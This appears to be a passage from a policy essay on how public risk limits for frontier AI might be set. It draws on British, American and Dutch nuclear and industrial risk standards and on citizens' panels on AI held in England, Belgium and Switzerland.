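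Experts must also decide how to handle their uncertainty. Suppose they think an attempt is equally likely to have a 0.001%, a 0.01% or a 0.1% chance of success. The middle estimate gives the original risk of 5 in 100,000, so a model would be allowed to double it. The average of the three is 0.037%, which gives a risk of 18.5 in 100,000, already over the limit before anyone releases a model. Statisticians can explain when each figure is appropriate, but the choice depends partly on how much weight to give the worst case.

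A statistical test can contain a hidden choice about who bears the burden of proof. If 10 of 100 novices complete a step without the model and 17 of 100 complete it with the model, the difference could be due to chance by the usual test, so the developer might report no significant effect. But the same data are consistent with a model that more than doubles the success rate. They would not be enough for a developer who must show that the model is safe, or for a regulator who must show that it is dangerous. The National Research Council's committee says that the standard assumption of no effect puts more of the burden on those who would restrict a hazardous activity than on those who would pursue it.

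The people affected sometimes want less caution. The US Food and Drug Administration used to require extensive safety and efficacy tests in animals before it allowed clinical trials. AIDS activists and doctors who ran trials pressed the agency to move faster because people were dying while they waited, and it eventually agreed to faster procedures in some situations. The tests had not changed, but patients had persuaded officials to reconsider whether it was worse to start trials too early or too late.

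A regulator could settle some of these matters in its original instruction by listing the harms that count, capping the total risk from all models, requiring the average estimate and making developers prove that they are within the limit. That would be far better than setting only a number. But nobody can foresee every such choice, and some become apparent only during the analysis.

### Taking turns

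The National Research Council had itself favoured separating facts cleanly from values. Under its 1983 report on risk assessment, known as the Red Book, scientists would identify a hazard, estimate people's exposure to it and work out how much harm a given dose would do. They would then combine the results into a summary for the officials making the decision. The summary was supposed to involve very little judgement. According to *Expanding the Rationale for Analysis and Deliberation* (Bradbury, 1998), the council still endorsed a two-step approach in 1989.

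The 1996 National Academies committee rejected this division. It thought officials, scientists and the people affected should discuss a problem before the analysis starts and return to it as results come in. As the committee wrote in its report, "Deliberation frames analysis and analysis informs deliberation." It still wanted experts to do the technical work, which it called indispensable. But it objected to bringing in the public only at the beginning or only at the end, because the most important choices may come in between. It also pointed out that scientists deliberate among themselves, for instance when they review each other's papers, so discussion helps to establish facts as well as values.

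A negotiation over American drinking water in 1992 and 1993 shows how this can work. Chlorine kills microbes in water but leaves by-products that may be harmful. The Environmental Protection Agency invited the interested parties to negotiate limits on these by-products, with a technical committee to analyse the risks. The negotiators soon found that they knew too little about the quality of untreated water to judge the danger of disinfecting it less. They agreed on a provisional limit, a second rule requiring large water suppliers to collect the missing data, and a plan to reconsider the limit a few years later.

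In East Liverpool, Ohio, the authorities tried to settle a dispute over a hazardous waste incinerator by running test burns to reduce the uncertainty, but the controversy grew. Some neighbours feared that by the time the tests ended, too much money would have been spent on the incinerator for the government to refuse it. Developers of frontier AI face the same suspicion when they test a model after paying to train it. Public discussion of thresholds would have more influence before a large training run than after it.

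In the virus example, alternation would mean calling the citizens back. They might first set the limit of 1 in 10,000. The experts would then return with three estimates of the chance of success and ask which mistake the citizens feared more. Later, the experts might report that a reliable test needs 8,000 novices and ask whether to pay for it or use a smaller test with a stricter threshold, a question the citizens could answer without designing the test.

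There is little evidence that this produces better decisions. The committee admitted that many of its examples had not been carefully evaluated and that nobody had clearly defined success. Bradbury, who was sympathetic, thought it fair to criticise the report for not fully explaining how involving citizens improves science. The committee also acknowledged legitimate concerns about practicality, including cost. For AI, alternation also gives a developer another chance to argue for convenient assumptions each time the discussion resumes.

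The committee did not recommend the full process for every decision. It accepted standard procedures for routine decisions, noting that the public had long trusted the institutions responsible for airline and car safety, though few people understood the engineering. It wanted more discussion for novel, complex or very controversial risks. The limit on AI-assisted pandemics fits that description, but later updates to a test that applies the limit probably do not.

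### Before and after an emergency

Citizens can't deliberate while an AI-assisted attack is under way, so *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* divides the work into four tasks. The right-hand column applies them to the invented example.

| Task | Who does it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Set values and acceptable risk | An assembly, beforehand | Chooses the limit and the harms that count |
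| Diagnose an incident | Specialists | Find out whether the model helped a group, and how |
| Respond to an emergency | Officials, within bounds the assembly helped to set | Suspend access to the model for up to 30 days |
| Review what officials did | An assembly, afterwards | Judges whether the suspension was within bounds |

Diagnosis has to be quick, but an assembly that sets values in advance benefits from working slowly. The essay's model is the French climate convention, whose members received a long-term emissions target and worked out policies to meet it while debating who should bear the burden.

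The essay's scheme could have made a difference in August 2026, when OpenAI alone decided whether its partial pause on Astra amounted to the halt it had promised. An assembly could have defined beforehand what a halt must include, and a later assembly could have judged whether OpenAI complied. The company could still have acted within hours.

The roles of the public and experts cannot be fully separated. To diagnose an incident, specialists must decide how much evidence it takes to blame the model, which raises the question of the burden of proof again. A review also depends on what the reviewers are allowed to see. If officials withhold test results because publishing them would be dangerous, an assembly may be unable to tell a justified suspension from an excessive one. It could appoint a few specialists of its own to read the secret material and answer its questions, but its members would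 then have to trust those specialists.

### Whether a numerical limit could bind yet

A binding limit needs an estimate that developers and regulators can both accept, and they do not have one for biological weapons. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that controlled studies found limited evidence that general-purpose models add much to what people can already do with the internet, and that the evidence from laboratory tasks is mixed. A later analysis argues that such assessments understate the risk because they exaggerate how hard practical skills are to acquire. High benchmark scores do not resolve the disagreement, because a model that answers questions well may still fail to get a novice through a whole experiment. In the invented example, the dispute is over whether the model raises the chance of success by a tenth or multiplies it by ten.

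Experts have also misjudged how soon models would reach a given capability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a study in which 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity predicted that AI would not match top virology teams at troubleshooting until after 2030. Later tests found that AI had already reached that level when they made the prediction.

Cyber risk is easier to study because researchers can safely test models on many hacking tasks. But a benchmark does not measure how many criminals will use a model or how well their targets will defend themselves. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* acknowledges in a footnote to its Cybench example that such links between capabilities and risks are still hard to establish.

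Many specialists share these doubts. One participant in the OECD's consultation wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability" of harm. In the accompanying survey, Schuett and colleagues found that private-sector experts were roughly neutral on deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (−0.08 on the scale from −2 to 2), while other respondents mildly favoured it (0.70). Respondents agreed much more strongly (1.49) that if a system exceeds a risk threshold, the company should examine the system further before deploying it.

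A regulator could therefore use a public limit now by requiring each developer to publish a range of risk estimates, having outsiders check it, and holding back a model for closer study if the upper end exceeds the limit. For example, the experts who gave three chances of success, from 0.001% to 0.1%, produced yearly risk estimates from 0.5 to 50 in 100,000, and the limit of 10 falls within that range. An automatic ban would depend entirely on whose estimate the regulator believed, but a duty to investigate would not. If even the lowest credible estimate were above the limit, the regulator could refuse the release without waiting for a more precise estimate.

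## How nuclear and industrial risk limits gained acceptance

Regulators in other industries already use public risk limits like those that might be used to block an AI model. Since the 1980s, authorities in Britain, the United States and the Netherlands have put figures on the risk of death that a nuclear plant or chemical works may impose. Officials and expert advisers proposed these figures, mostly based on risks that people already ran. All three countries let outsiders argue about the figures, but none asked the public to choose them.

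### The Sizewell B inquiry

In the early 1980s the Central Electricity Generating Board, the public body that produced power in England and Wales, wanted to build a pressurised water reactor at Sizewell in Suffolk. Sir Frank Layfield, a planning barrister, held a public inquiry from January 1983 to March 1985 and reported on it in *Sizewell B Public Inquiry* (1987). He wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk", but concluded that people had too little information to understand how officials regulated nuclear safety. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond to them.

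The result was HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), a guide for general readers, revised in 1992. HSE recalled that many experts had opposed such a discussion. Some thought the figures too uncertain and too difficult for most people to grasp, and others thought that publishing them would prompt objections to things that did not really bother anyone. People make a similar case today for leaving AI thresholds to specialists. HSE answered that the people who bear a risk should have a part in the final judgement, and that experts should give them the best available advice.

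Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) first set the highest tolerable risk for any large group of workers at about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year, because only a few groups, such as fishermen, divers and demolition workers, faced a higher risk. It set the limit for members of the public ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. It considered a risk of 1 in a million, roughly that of electrocution at home, broadly acceptable. People generally accept such a risk without trying to reduce it, and HSE would not normally ask a company to spend money on doing so.

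These figures describe what people put up with, which may differ from what they would choose. HSE recognised this difference, noting that people demand much lower risks from other people's activities than from their own, and that they may dread radiation more than an equally deadly hazard they understand.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Even when a plant meets the 1 in 10,000 limit, its operator must keep reducing the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A risk reaches that point when the cost of the next precaution would be grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. Parliament wrote the duty to do what is reasonably practicable into the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, and the test of gross disproportion dates from a 1949 court case about a coal mine accident. HSE applies the test more strictly the closer a risk is to the limit.

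As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance a year of dying because of it. Over 30 years the plant would kill 1.5 of them on average. A £10 million filter would halve the risk and save 0.75 lives. If officials value each life saved at £2 million, the benefit is £1.5 million, and the filter costs nearly seven times that. An inspector who considers costs grossly disproportionate only above ten times the benefit would make the operator buy the filter, but one who sets the threshold at three times would not. If each neighbour's risk were only 1 in 500,000 a year, the benefit would fall to £60,000 and hardly any inspector would require the filter. Applying ALARP therefore takes a value judgement separate from the one that sets the upper limit.

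ALARP also keeps a limit from becoming a target. A British plant operator whose risk is just below the limit must still show why it could not reasonably make the plant safer, whereas a capability threshold alone requires nothing more of a developer whose model scores just below it.

### What the British consultations changed

HSE invited comments on its 1988 guide and published them. The barrister Michael Barnes then examined the guide more closely at a second public inquiry, which was open to objectors and concerned a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point in Somerset. Barnes argued that the risk to any member of the public should be no more than 1 in 100,000 a year. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the most that any large industrial plant could impose, but adopted Barnes's figure, which was ten times stricter, as the benchmark for new nuclear stations.

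Barnes had less success with his proposal to limit workers' average risk to 1 in 5,000. HSE would use the figure only as a check for managers, because a company could lower the average by counting more people who never went near the radiation. HSE also weakened its own 1988 proposal that a whole programme of modern reactors should cause no more than one considerable accident in 10,000 years. By 1992 it preferred a limit for each plant, since nobody knew what risks future designs would carry and companies would propose stations one at a time. A cap on the total risk from all AI models would face the same difficulty.

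HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the framework to other industries. More than 150 people and organisations had responded to a draft, most of them favourably. HSE then clarified that it was explaining its own decisions, not instructing companies, and expanded the sections on risk assessment and good practice. Its account of the changes doesn't mention revising any numbers. Barnes had months of hearings and a particular reactor to examine, which may be why he accomplished more than the written responses did.

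The 2001 document also limits the risk of accidents that kill many people at once. HSE regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of the oil and chemical installations on Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the study, companies made improvements, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. Elected politicians therefore helped set this limit, but they did so by accepting the risk at one existing site, and officials later turned that judgement into a general rule.

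According to HSE, the limits on individual risk "rarely bite". Even in construction, the annual death rate among workers in 1999–2000 was about 1 in 21,000, far below the ceiling of 1 in 1,000. Inspectors rely more on established good practice, which they expect every site to follow whatever its estimated risk. Public concern can also lead HSE to act when the risk is low. Gas killed only about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in the late 1990s, but HSE took firm action against landlords who skipped safety checks, partly because their tenants were often young people with little choice.

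Britain has since reopened the question of who should set the standard. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) argued that British nuclear regulators often demand costly precautions out of proportion to the risk. He recommended that the government, instead of individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. In March 2026, ministers accepted all 47 of his taskforce's recommendations, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), which discusses how the changes might weaken regulators' independence. Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* reports that the government will define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and that an expert panel would review how the nuclear industry applies HSE's framework.

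This would make the standard more democratic in one sense, because voters can remove a government but not an inspector. But the government also wants to build reactors faster and more cheaply, and it gave the review to experts. Giving elected politicians more control over a risk limit does not necessarily give the public a larger part in setting it.

### The American safety goals

The US Congress left a regulator to decide how safe nuclear plants should be. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of public health and safety but did not define it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. The NRC, which took over reactor regulation in the 1970s, at first did not state how safe a plant should be. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a presidential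 commission told the NRC to explain its safety philosophy.

The NRC's standing committee of expert advisers drew up the first formal proposal in 1980. It called the choice of safety criteria a mainly social and political task, but proposed numbers to give people something to discuss. For most of the risks, it proposed an upper limit that no plant should exceed and a lower goal. The nuclear industry's trade association also suggested a limit, under which a plant should add no more than 1 in 100,000 to anyone's yearly risk of death. Starr, by then at the electricity industry's research institute, proposed a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 and a design target 10,000 times lower.

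The public process took five years. In 1981 the NRC held two workshops where people from industry, universities and public interest groups discussed the options. It published a draft in February 1982, took written comments and held four public meetings that year, according to the NRC's *Safety Goals for the Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* (2001). In 1983 it adopted revised goals for a two-year trial.

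During the trial, NRC staff reviewed a few past decisions to see whether the goals would have changed them. They found the decisions generally consistent with the goals, although the result depended on how they applied the goals and handled uncertainty. The NRC did not use the goals to license plants during this period, and nobody could argue about them in its hearings. The trial therefore tested whether regulators could work with the goals, but a plant's neighbours had no chance to test them against an actual reactor.

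The commissioners adopted the final policy in August 1986. Its best-known part is the 0.1% rule. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. If about 5 in 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year, the goal is:

0.001 × 5 in 10,000 = 5 in 10 million

A similar rule covers cancer. About 2 in 1,000 people die of cancer each year, and a plant may add about 2 deaths per million people. The NRC's first figure, which covers only prompt deaths in accidents, is 200 times lower than HSE's British limit of 1 in 10,000. However, the NRC's figure is a goal for the average neighbour, while HSE's is a ceiling for the person most at risk from a plant.

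The NRC kept the draft's 0.1% figure, although many companies thought 1% more appropriate. According to the NRC, it made three changes after the 1982 comment round, when the commissioners were drawing on advice from their staff and the expert advisers. It narrowed the area for the cancer goal from 50 miles around a plant to 10, so that distant residents with little exposure would no longer pull down the average. A staff steering group favoured the smaller area, and the advisers agreed. The NRC also dropped a guideline for weighing the cost of further safety improvements and moved away from a numerical limit on core meltdowns, although the advisers had wanted more emphasis on a numerical goal for meltdowns.

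In comments on a related policy, environmental groups argued that the NRC relied too heavily on probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates accident rates from the failure rates of parts, especially when it combined the method with safety goals (NRC). The final policy partly addresses this concern by requiring attention to uncertainty and keeping the older rules on containment, backup systems and emergency planning, whatever the estimated accident rate.

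The policy was also never a regulation and does not bind plant operators directly, but it influenced how the NRC decides whether to require improvements at existing plants. A resident who showed that a reactor exceeded the 0.1% goal would have given the NRC one factor to consider, but would have had no right to have the reactor shut.

### The Dutch group-risk formula

The Netherlands has many chemical works close to housing, and its environment ministry developed limits for them in the 1980s. The ministry started from the death rate among young teenagers, the age group least likely to die. That rate was about 1 in 10,000 a year, and the ministry decided that an industrial site should add no more than 1% to it, or 1 in a million. The limit applies to a place, and officials calculate the risk for an imaginary person who stands there unprotected all year.

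A separate formula for group risk covers accidents that kill ten or more people:

highest yearly chance = 0.001 ÷ (number of deaths)²

For 50 deaths, the formula gives 0.001 ÷ 2,500, or 1 in 2.5 million a year. HSE would tolerate such an accident 500 times as often. Because the formula squares the number of deaths, an accident ten times as deadly has to be a hundred times as rare. In 1980, the NRC's advisers had proposed a much milder weighting against large accidents, under which 100 early deaths in one accident would count as about 250.

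Ministers set out the limits in policy papers, which parliament debated. A government decree of 2004 made the individual limit of 1 in a million binding for new housing, but treated the group-risk formula as a guide value. A municipal council could approve a plan that exceeded the guide value if it explained why. A planning law in force since 2024 keeps the individual limit and deals with group risk mainly through zones around hazardous sites.

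In the Netherlands, national officials supply a numerical risk limit, and a local council that residents can vote out must justify any departure from it. This works because the council can weigh a particular chemical plant against particular houses, and residents can challenge the council's plan in court.

| | Who proposed the numbers | Who could object | Who adopted them | Who applies them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
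| Britain | HSE officials, and Barnes for new reactors | Participants in inquiries and consultations | HSE, as policy under a 1974 Act | Inspectors, through licences and enforcement |
| United States | The NRC and its expert advisers | Workshop participants and commenters | The NRC's commissioners | The NRC, when it writes or revises rules |
| Netherlands | The environment ministry | Members of parliament, and residents in planning cases | Ministers, after parliamentary debate | Municipalities and provinces, through permits and zoning |
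| Frontier AI companies | Company staff | Anyone informally, with no right to a reply | Company executives and boards | The companies |

### Whether the inquiries ratified decisions already made

Critics of the British inquiries doubted that the public could change much. In *Rationality and Ritual* (1982), the sociologist Brian Wynne studied an earlier inquiry, held in 1977, into a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel at Windscale. He argued that the inquiry worked as a ritual, presenting a political choice about nuclear power as the outcome of an impartial search for facts. Objectors who questioned the need for the technology or distrusted the institutions in charge of it ended up arguing about technical evidence.

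The order of events at Sizewell supports part of this criticism, because the public could comment on how much risk a nuclear station may impose only after the government had approved the station that prompted the question. In January 1987 the MP Simon Hughes asked whether HSE could consult people about tolerable risk before the House of Commons debated Layfield's report, according to Hansard (1987), the official record of Parliament. A minister began his reply by pointing to the Energy Secretary's quasi-judicial role. The Energy Secretary approved the reactor that March. HSE published its guide on 4 February 1988, and Hansard (1988) gives 6 May as the deadline for comments.

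Defenders can reply that the question arose from the inquiry. HSE acknowledged that before Layfield, officials had tended to regard the size of industrial risks as a matter for experts. His recommendation came too late to affect the approval of Sizewell B, but it gave objectors at Hinkley Point a published standard to attack, which Barnes's conclusions then tightened for new reactors. Ministers also could not approve Sizewell B alone, because the nuclear inspectors had to license the reactor separately and could refuse.

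Both sides are probably right about different decisions. The inquiries did little to reopen the national choice to build nuclear power stations, but they had a real effect on the safety standard for later stations. This public influence was modest, but it is more than anyone outside an AI company now has over the company's next threshold. It depended on an inspector with the time and independence to question the officials' figures, and on officials who had to answer.

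### How far the comparison with AI holds

Nuclear regulators did not have long records of catastrophic accidents either. They estimated the chance of one by tracing how a series of smaller failures could cause it, using measured failure rates for pumps, valves and power supplies, and engineering judgement where data were lacking. HSE warned against taking the result literally. It used "a chance of 1 in a million" to mean a risk about a hundred times lower than the familiar risk of dying in a traffic accident.

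An AI model has no pumps or valves with known failure rates, and HSE was already cautious about much simpler software in 1992. It would not accept a claim that a reactor's computer system would fail less than about once in every 10,000 times it was needed. Engineers could not test every combination of inputs, and separate teams writing the same program sometimes made the same mistakes. HSE therefore insisted on a simpler, hardwired backup that could shut the reactor down if the software failed.

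Testing alone would have taken a long time to justify even that figure. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, engineers need about 30,000 consecutive failure-free tests, and the tests must resemble real use. An AI developer can run millions of tests, but a random sample of ordinary requests reveals little about the danger from someone seeking help with a weapon, who will search for the rare request that gets past the safeguards. Developers have no equally dependable hardwired backup for a model that gives out dangerous knowledge, because they cannot take the knowledge back.

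The NRC avoided this problem by excluding sabotage and the theft of nuclear material from its 1983 goals, saying it had no basis for measuring those risks. It promised to keep them very low by other means. Deliberate misuse is one of the main dangers of frontier AI, so a risk limit that excluded it would miss much of what the public wants protection from. Nuclear practice is a better precedent for limits on accidents, such as an AI system failing while it controls a power grid.

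A reactor also stays in one place, so regulators can estimate the risk to the people who live nearby and invite them to an inquiry. Living near a data centre doesn't increase a person's risk from an AI-assisted epidemic. Because that risk extends to everyone, limits on individual risk are nearly useless. If a model exposed each of the world's 8 billion people to HSE's limit, a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year, 800,000 people would die in an average year. Even the "broadly acceptable" risk of 1 in a million would mean 8,000 deaths a year.

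Limits on group risk fit better, but they give very different answers for very large disasters. For an epidemic that kills a million people, the Dutch formula would allow a yearly chance of 0.001 ÷ 1,000,000², or 1 in a million billion. The British limit of 50 deaths once in 5,000 years averages 0.01 deaths a year. For the same epidemic, that average would allow a yearly chance of 1 in 100 million, 10 million times the Dutch figure. HSE cautions that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not suit even a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. A government that wanted a limit for AI could not simply copy one of these, because it would first have to ask people how much worse they consider one enormous disaster than many small ones.

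Nuclear power and frontier AI differ in their regulators' powers as well as their hazards. British nuclear inspectors controlled a reactor from design to closure. The operator needed a licence before building and the inspectors' consent at important later steps, including each restart after a periodic shutdown. It also had to satisfy the inspectors with a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the plant was safe enough. HSE wrote that an operator must meet the basic standards even if doing so put it out of business. By contrast, no official had to consent before OpenAI continued some of its work on Astra in August 2026.

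Khlaaf and Myers West base their argument on this contrast. They accuse AI companies and some AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning the use of established terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" in a weaker sense. Companies can then appear to meet the standards of older industries without proving that the risk is below a limit society has accepted. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject competition with China as an excuse. They point out that American engineers developed the first methods of nuclear risk analysis during an arms race with the Soviet Union, yet Starr still left the decision on acceptable risk to society.

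The history supports the main point of the comparison between nuclear power and AI, but describing safety thresholds as the product of broad democratic deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts makes the nuclear precedent sound more democratic than it was. In Britain and the United States, specialists set the numerical limits and the public mostly reacted to them. The stronger contrast is that these specialists worked for public bodies with no reactors to sell, whereas AI companies set thresholds for their own products.

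Their paper is mainly about military systems and critical infrastructure, where the nuclear comparison is strongest. An AI system that helps run a reactor or a weapon has a defined job and an identifiable operator, and existing safety standards apply to its surroundings. A general-purpose model that millions of people can use for almost anything has none of these. Fingleton's review is also a warning against copying nuclear procedures too closely. It found that safety cases had become a paper exercise for regulatory approval, and recommended returning them to their original purpose as working documents for the people who run a plant.

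ALARP may be easier to apply to AI than any of the numerical limits. A regulator that could not say whether the yearly chance of a catastrophe was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 could still ask a developer why it had not adopted a safeguard that a competitor already used at modest cost. The developer would have to adopt the safeguard or show that its cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. British inspectors similarly start from good practice and turn to risk estimates only where that is not enough. But the companies building the most advanced models largely set good practice themselves, so the regulator would need enough expertise to recognise when the whole industry was doing too little, and the power to refuse a release on that ground.

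## What citizens' panels on AI have concluded

None of the main citizens' panels on AI held independently of developers since 2023 set a capability or risk threshold, and no organiser asked for one. The organisers brought together people chosen by lot for several days and asked what they thought of AI in general, whereas nuclear regulators gave the public a figure to debate. The panels are therefore only indirect evidence about thresholds. They show how lay people handle a technical subject when they have time and advice, and whether participants bring up severe risks on their own.

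### Three panels chosen by lot

The campaign group Connected by Data, which now runs the secretariat of the Citizens' Track, convened the People's Panel on AI in England in the week of the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. According to its *People's Panel on AI* (2023), 11 people took part, one fewer than planned. Tennison and Davies write in *Let's give people power over AI* that the Sortition Foundation drew the members at random to reflect the country's mix of ages, ethnic groups, regions and familiarity with AI. Over four days, the members attended public events around the summit, tried out AI tools, questioned experts and watched the summit's livestream. The organisers asked them to sum up what they had learned, compare it with their hopes, imagine how people might take part in decisions about AI, and make recommendations.

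Belgium's foreign ministry held a larger panel over three weekends between February and April 2024, while Belgium chaired the meetings of EU governments. According to the Belgian presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the organisers posted 16,200 invitations and received 1,170 acceptances, about 7%. They sent half the letters to people in poorer circumstances, who volunteer less often, and reserved a third of the 60 seats for people aged 16 to 25. Members received €320 each, parents could use free child care, and only three members dropped out.

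The Belgian organisers asked how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what European governments and companies should focus on over the next five years. They left out explanations of how the technology works because they saw the citizens' expertise as "social and human, not technological". The panel began with demonstrations of 15 AI applications and members' reactions to them. Petit and Oleart (2026), who attended as observers, report in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that more than 40 experts contributed. The panel's first weekend came two months after negotiators had settled the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, too late to influence it.

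In November 2025 the AI centre of EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, held a four-day assembly with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) documents the recruitment in unusual detail. The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland, and 734 people answered a survey. Of these, 177 were willing to give up four days, and 40 took part. University graduates made up 44% of the survey respondents and 49% of the volunteers, while people on the political right made up 11% and 7%. A weighted draw brought the share of graduates down to 38%, but it could not correct for the absence of the nine in ten people who never answered the letter and may care less about AI.

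Marcel Salathé, an EPFL professor, explained the history of AI, how it works and the data, computing power and energy it needs. Two members of the national parliament talked about digital sovereignty, security and regulation. The participants then chose their own subjects by sorting their concerns into eight groups and keeping five.

### What the panels recommended

On a generous reading, three of the panels' 35 recommendations address one of the four systemic risks in the EU's code of practice. The Belgian panel wanted action against deepfakes that manipulate voters, and a common European defence against AI-assisted cyberattacks. The Swiss panel wanted a federal task force on cybercrime. None of the 35 is about biological weapons or a model that escapes human control. Most concern schools, jobs, copyright, research funding, the environment or the public's own role.

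| Panel | Members | Days | Recommendations | On a systemic risk | Stating a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, 2023 | 11 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Belgium, 2024 | 60 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 | 4 | 19 | 1 | 1 |

(The Swiss organisers speak of 20 proposals, but the English version of the final text numbers 19.)

Four recommendations state a limit, but none concerns how capable a model may become or how likely a disaster may be. The Swiss assembly wanted authors to be able to refuse to let AI use their work. The Belgian panel wanted a "red line" to protect European values such as privacy and transparency, and wanted people to keep the final say in medicine and war. It also objected that the AI Act treats deepfakes as low risk, and asked for them to count as high risk.

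The Belgian panel's demand on deepfakes comes closest to setting a threshold. The members learned how the Act classified deepfakes, disagreed with the classification, and said which category they wanted. They could do this because the Act already had categories to choose from. A panel that was shown a developer's capability levels, and what each would mean in practice, might be able to do the same.

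The English panel also discussed red lines. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Perspectives from the AI Fringe 2023*, members thought AI should not deepen inequality or division, support discriminatory profiling, abuse personal data, or replace human contact where people do better with it. These limits all concern AI's effects on society, but members were aware of more extreme dangers too. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) records that they wanted to hear more about "practical safety systems to address AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction". This was a reasonable request, since they felt they had heard too little to recommend anything.

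The Swiss result is harder to explain, because the participants chose the subjects. In the survey beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely worried that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Respondents could also name up to two priorities for Swiss policy, and 21% of their answers were for preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI, compared with 36% for protecting personal data. Yet loss of control was not among the assembly's five subjects. It appears only in the preamble, where participants asked for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself. The talks had mostly been about other matters, and participants may also have preferred problems that a Swiss government could do something about.

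All three panels wanted binding rules from public authorities. A member in England asked, "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?" The Belgians suggested that Europe should be able to force companies to withdraw systems that break its rules or that people misuse. The Swiss wanted an independent body to audit companies against ethical criteria. Only 6% of people surveyed there thought technology companies should bear the main responsibility for governing AI.

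The panels differed on what role citizens should have, and not all of them sought more power for people chosen by lot, as their own members were. The English panel wanted citizens "at the heart of decision making", with experts supplying evidence, and compared its work to jury service. The Belgian panel wanted independent experts to advise in public and elected officials to make the final decisions. The Swiss panel wanted politicians, experts and citizens to guide and assess national policy together.

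None of the convenors' reports records a government adopting a recommendation because a panel had made it. Most of the reports were written within months of the last session, so they could not have recorded later effects. The convenors had also promised little. Belgium's FPS Foreign Affairs, the ministry in charge, said the citizens' vision would inspire and inform Belgian and European policy. The Swiss organisers promised to publicise the proposals and explore how to use them. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance somewhat resembles the global governing body that the English panel wanted, but it makes no binding rules, and many others had also asked for such a body.

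Other recent exercises have come no closer to a threshold. In spring 2026 the University of Edinburgh brought together 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public for one day. They attended as stakeholders and were not selected by lot. The Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* lists proposals on skills, computing infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight. For example, participants wanted a law letting companies use Scottish patients' data only if the public benefited, and they wanted the UK to set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI.

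Project Save the World, a peace initiative, directly addressed catastrophic risk in its AI Risk Inquiry. In one discussion, published in Peace Magazine as *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence*, a participant urged preventive measures now because people might be unable to stop a superintelligent system later. *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (Peace Magazine, 2026) includes a proposal for a global citizens' assembly chosen by lot. The Edinburgh participants also proposed that a later assembly deliberate on AI.

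### How deliberation changed opinions

The Belgian organisers gave members the same questionnaire at the start and the end, with answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement or question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust artificial intelligence | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI threatens employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Can citizens drawn by lot develop a vision on complex issues? | 3.8 | 4.4 |
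| Do you trust the European institutions? | 3.5 | 3.4 |

The largest changes are unlikely to be due to chance. If individual answers typically varied by about one point, random variation would move the average of a group of 60 by only about 0.2. The causes of the changes are harder to identify because there was no comparison group of people who did not take part. The discussions, speakers, demonstrations and three months of news could all have contributed. The questionnaire also measured only attitudes, not what members had learned.

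Opinions moved in the same direction elsewhere. An exit survey of 39 Swiss participants found a statistically significant shift towards a more favourable view of AI. Tennison and Davies recall that fear was the main emotion at the start of the English panel, and that members grew more hopeful as they discovered what AI systems couldn't do. ChatGPT, for example, couldn't tell them that day's weather because its training data ended at a fixed date.

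That reassurance was short-lived because chatbots have since gained access to the web. A panel that accepted a loose threshold because models could not yet do something dangerous would have to meet again once they could.

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superhuman AI likely to cause human extinction. After the talk, a Harvard physicist raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 89 of about 180 people answered the same questions before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar disaster if companies carried on largely unimpeded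 rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

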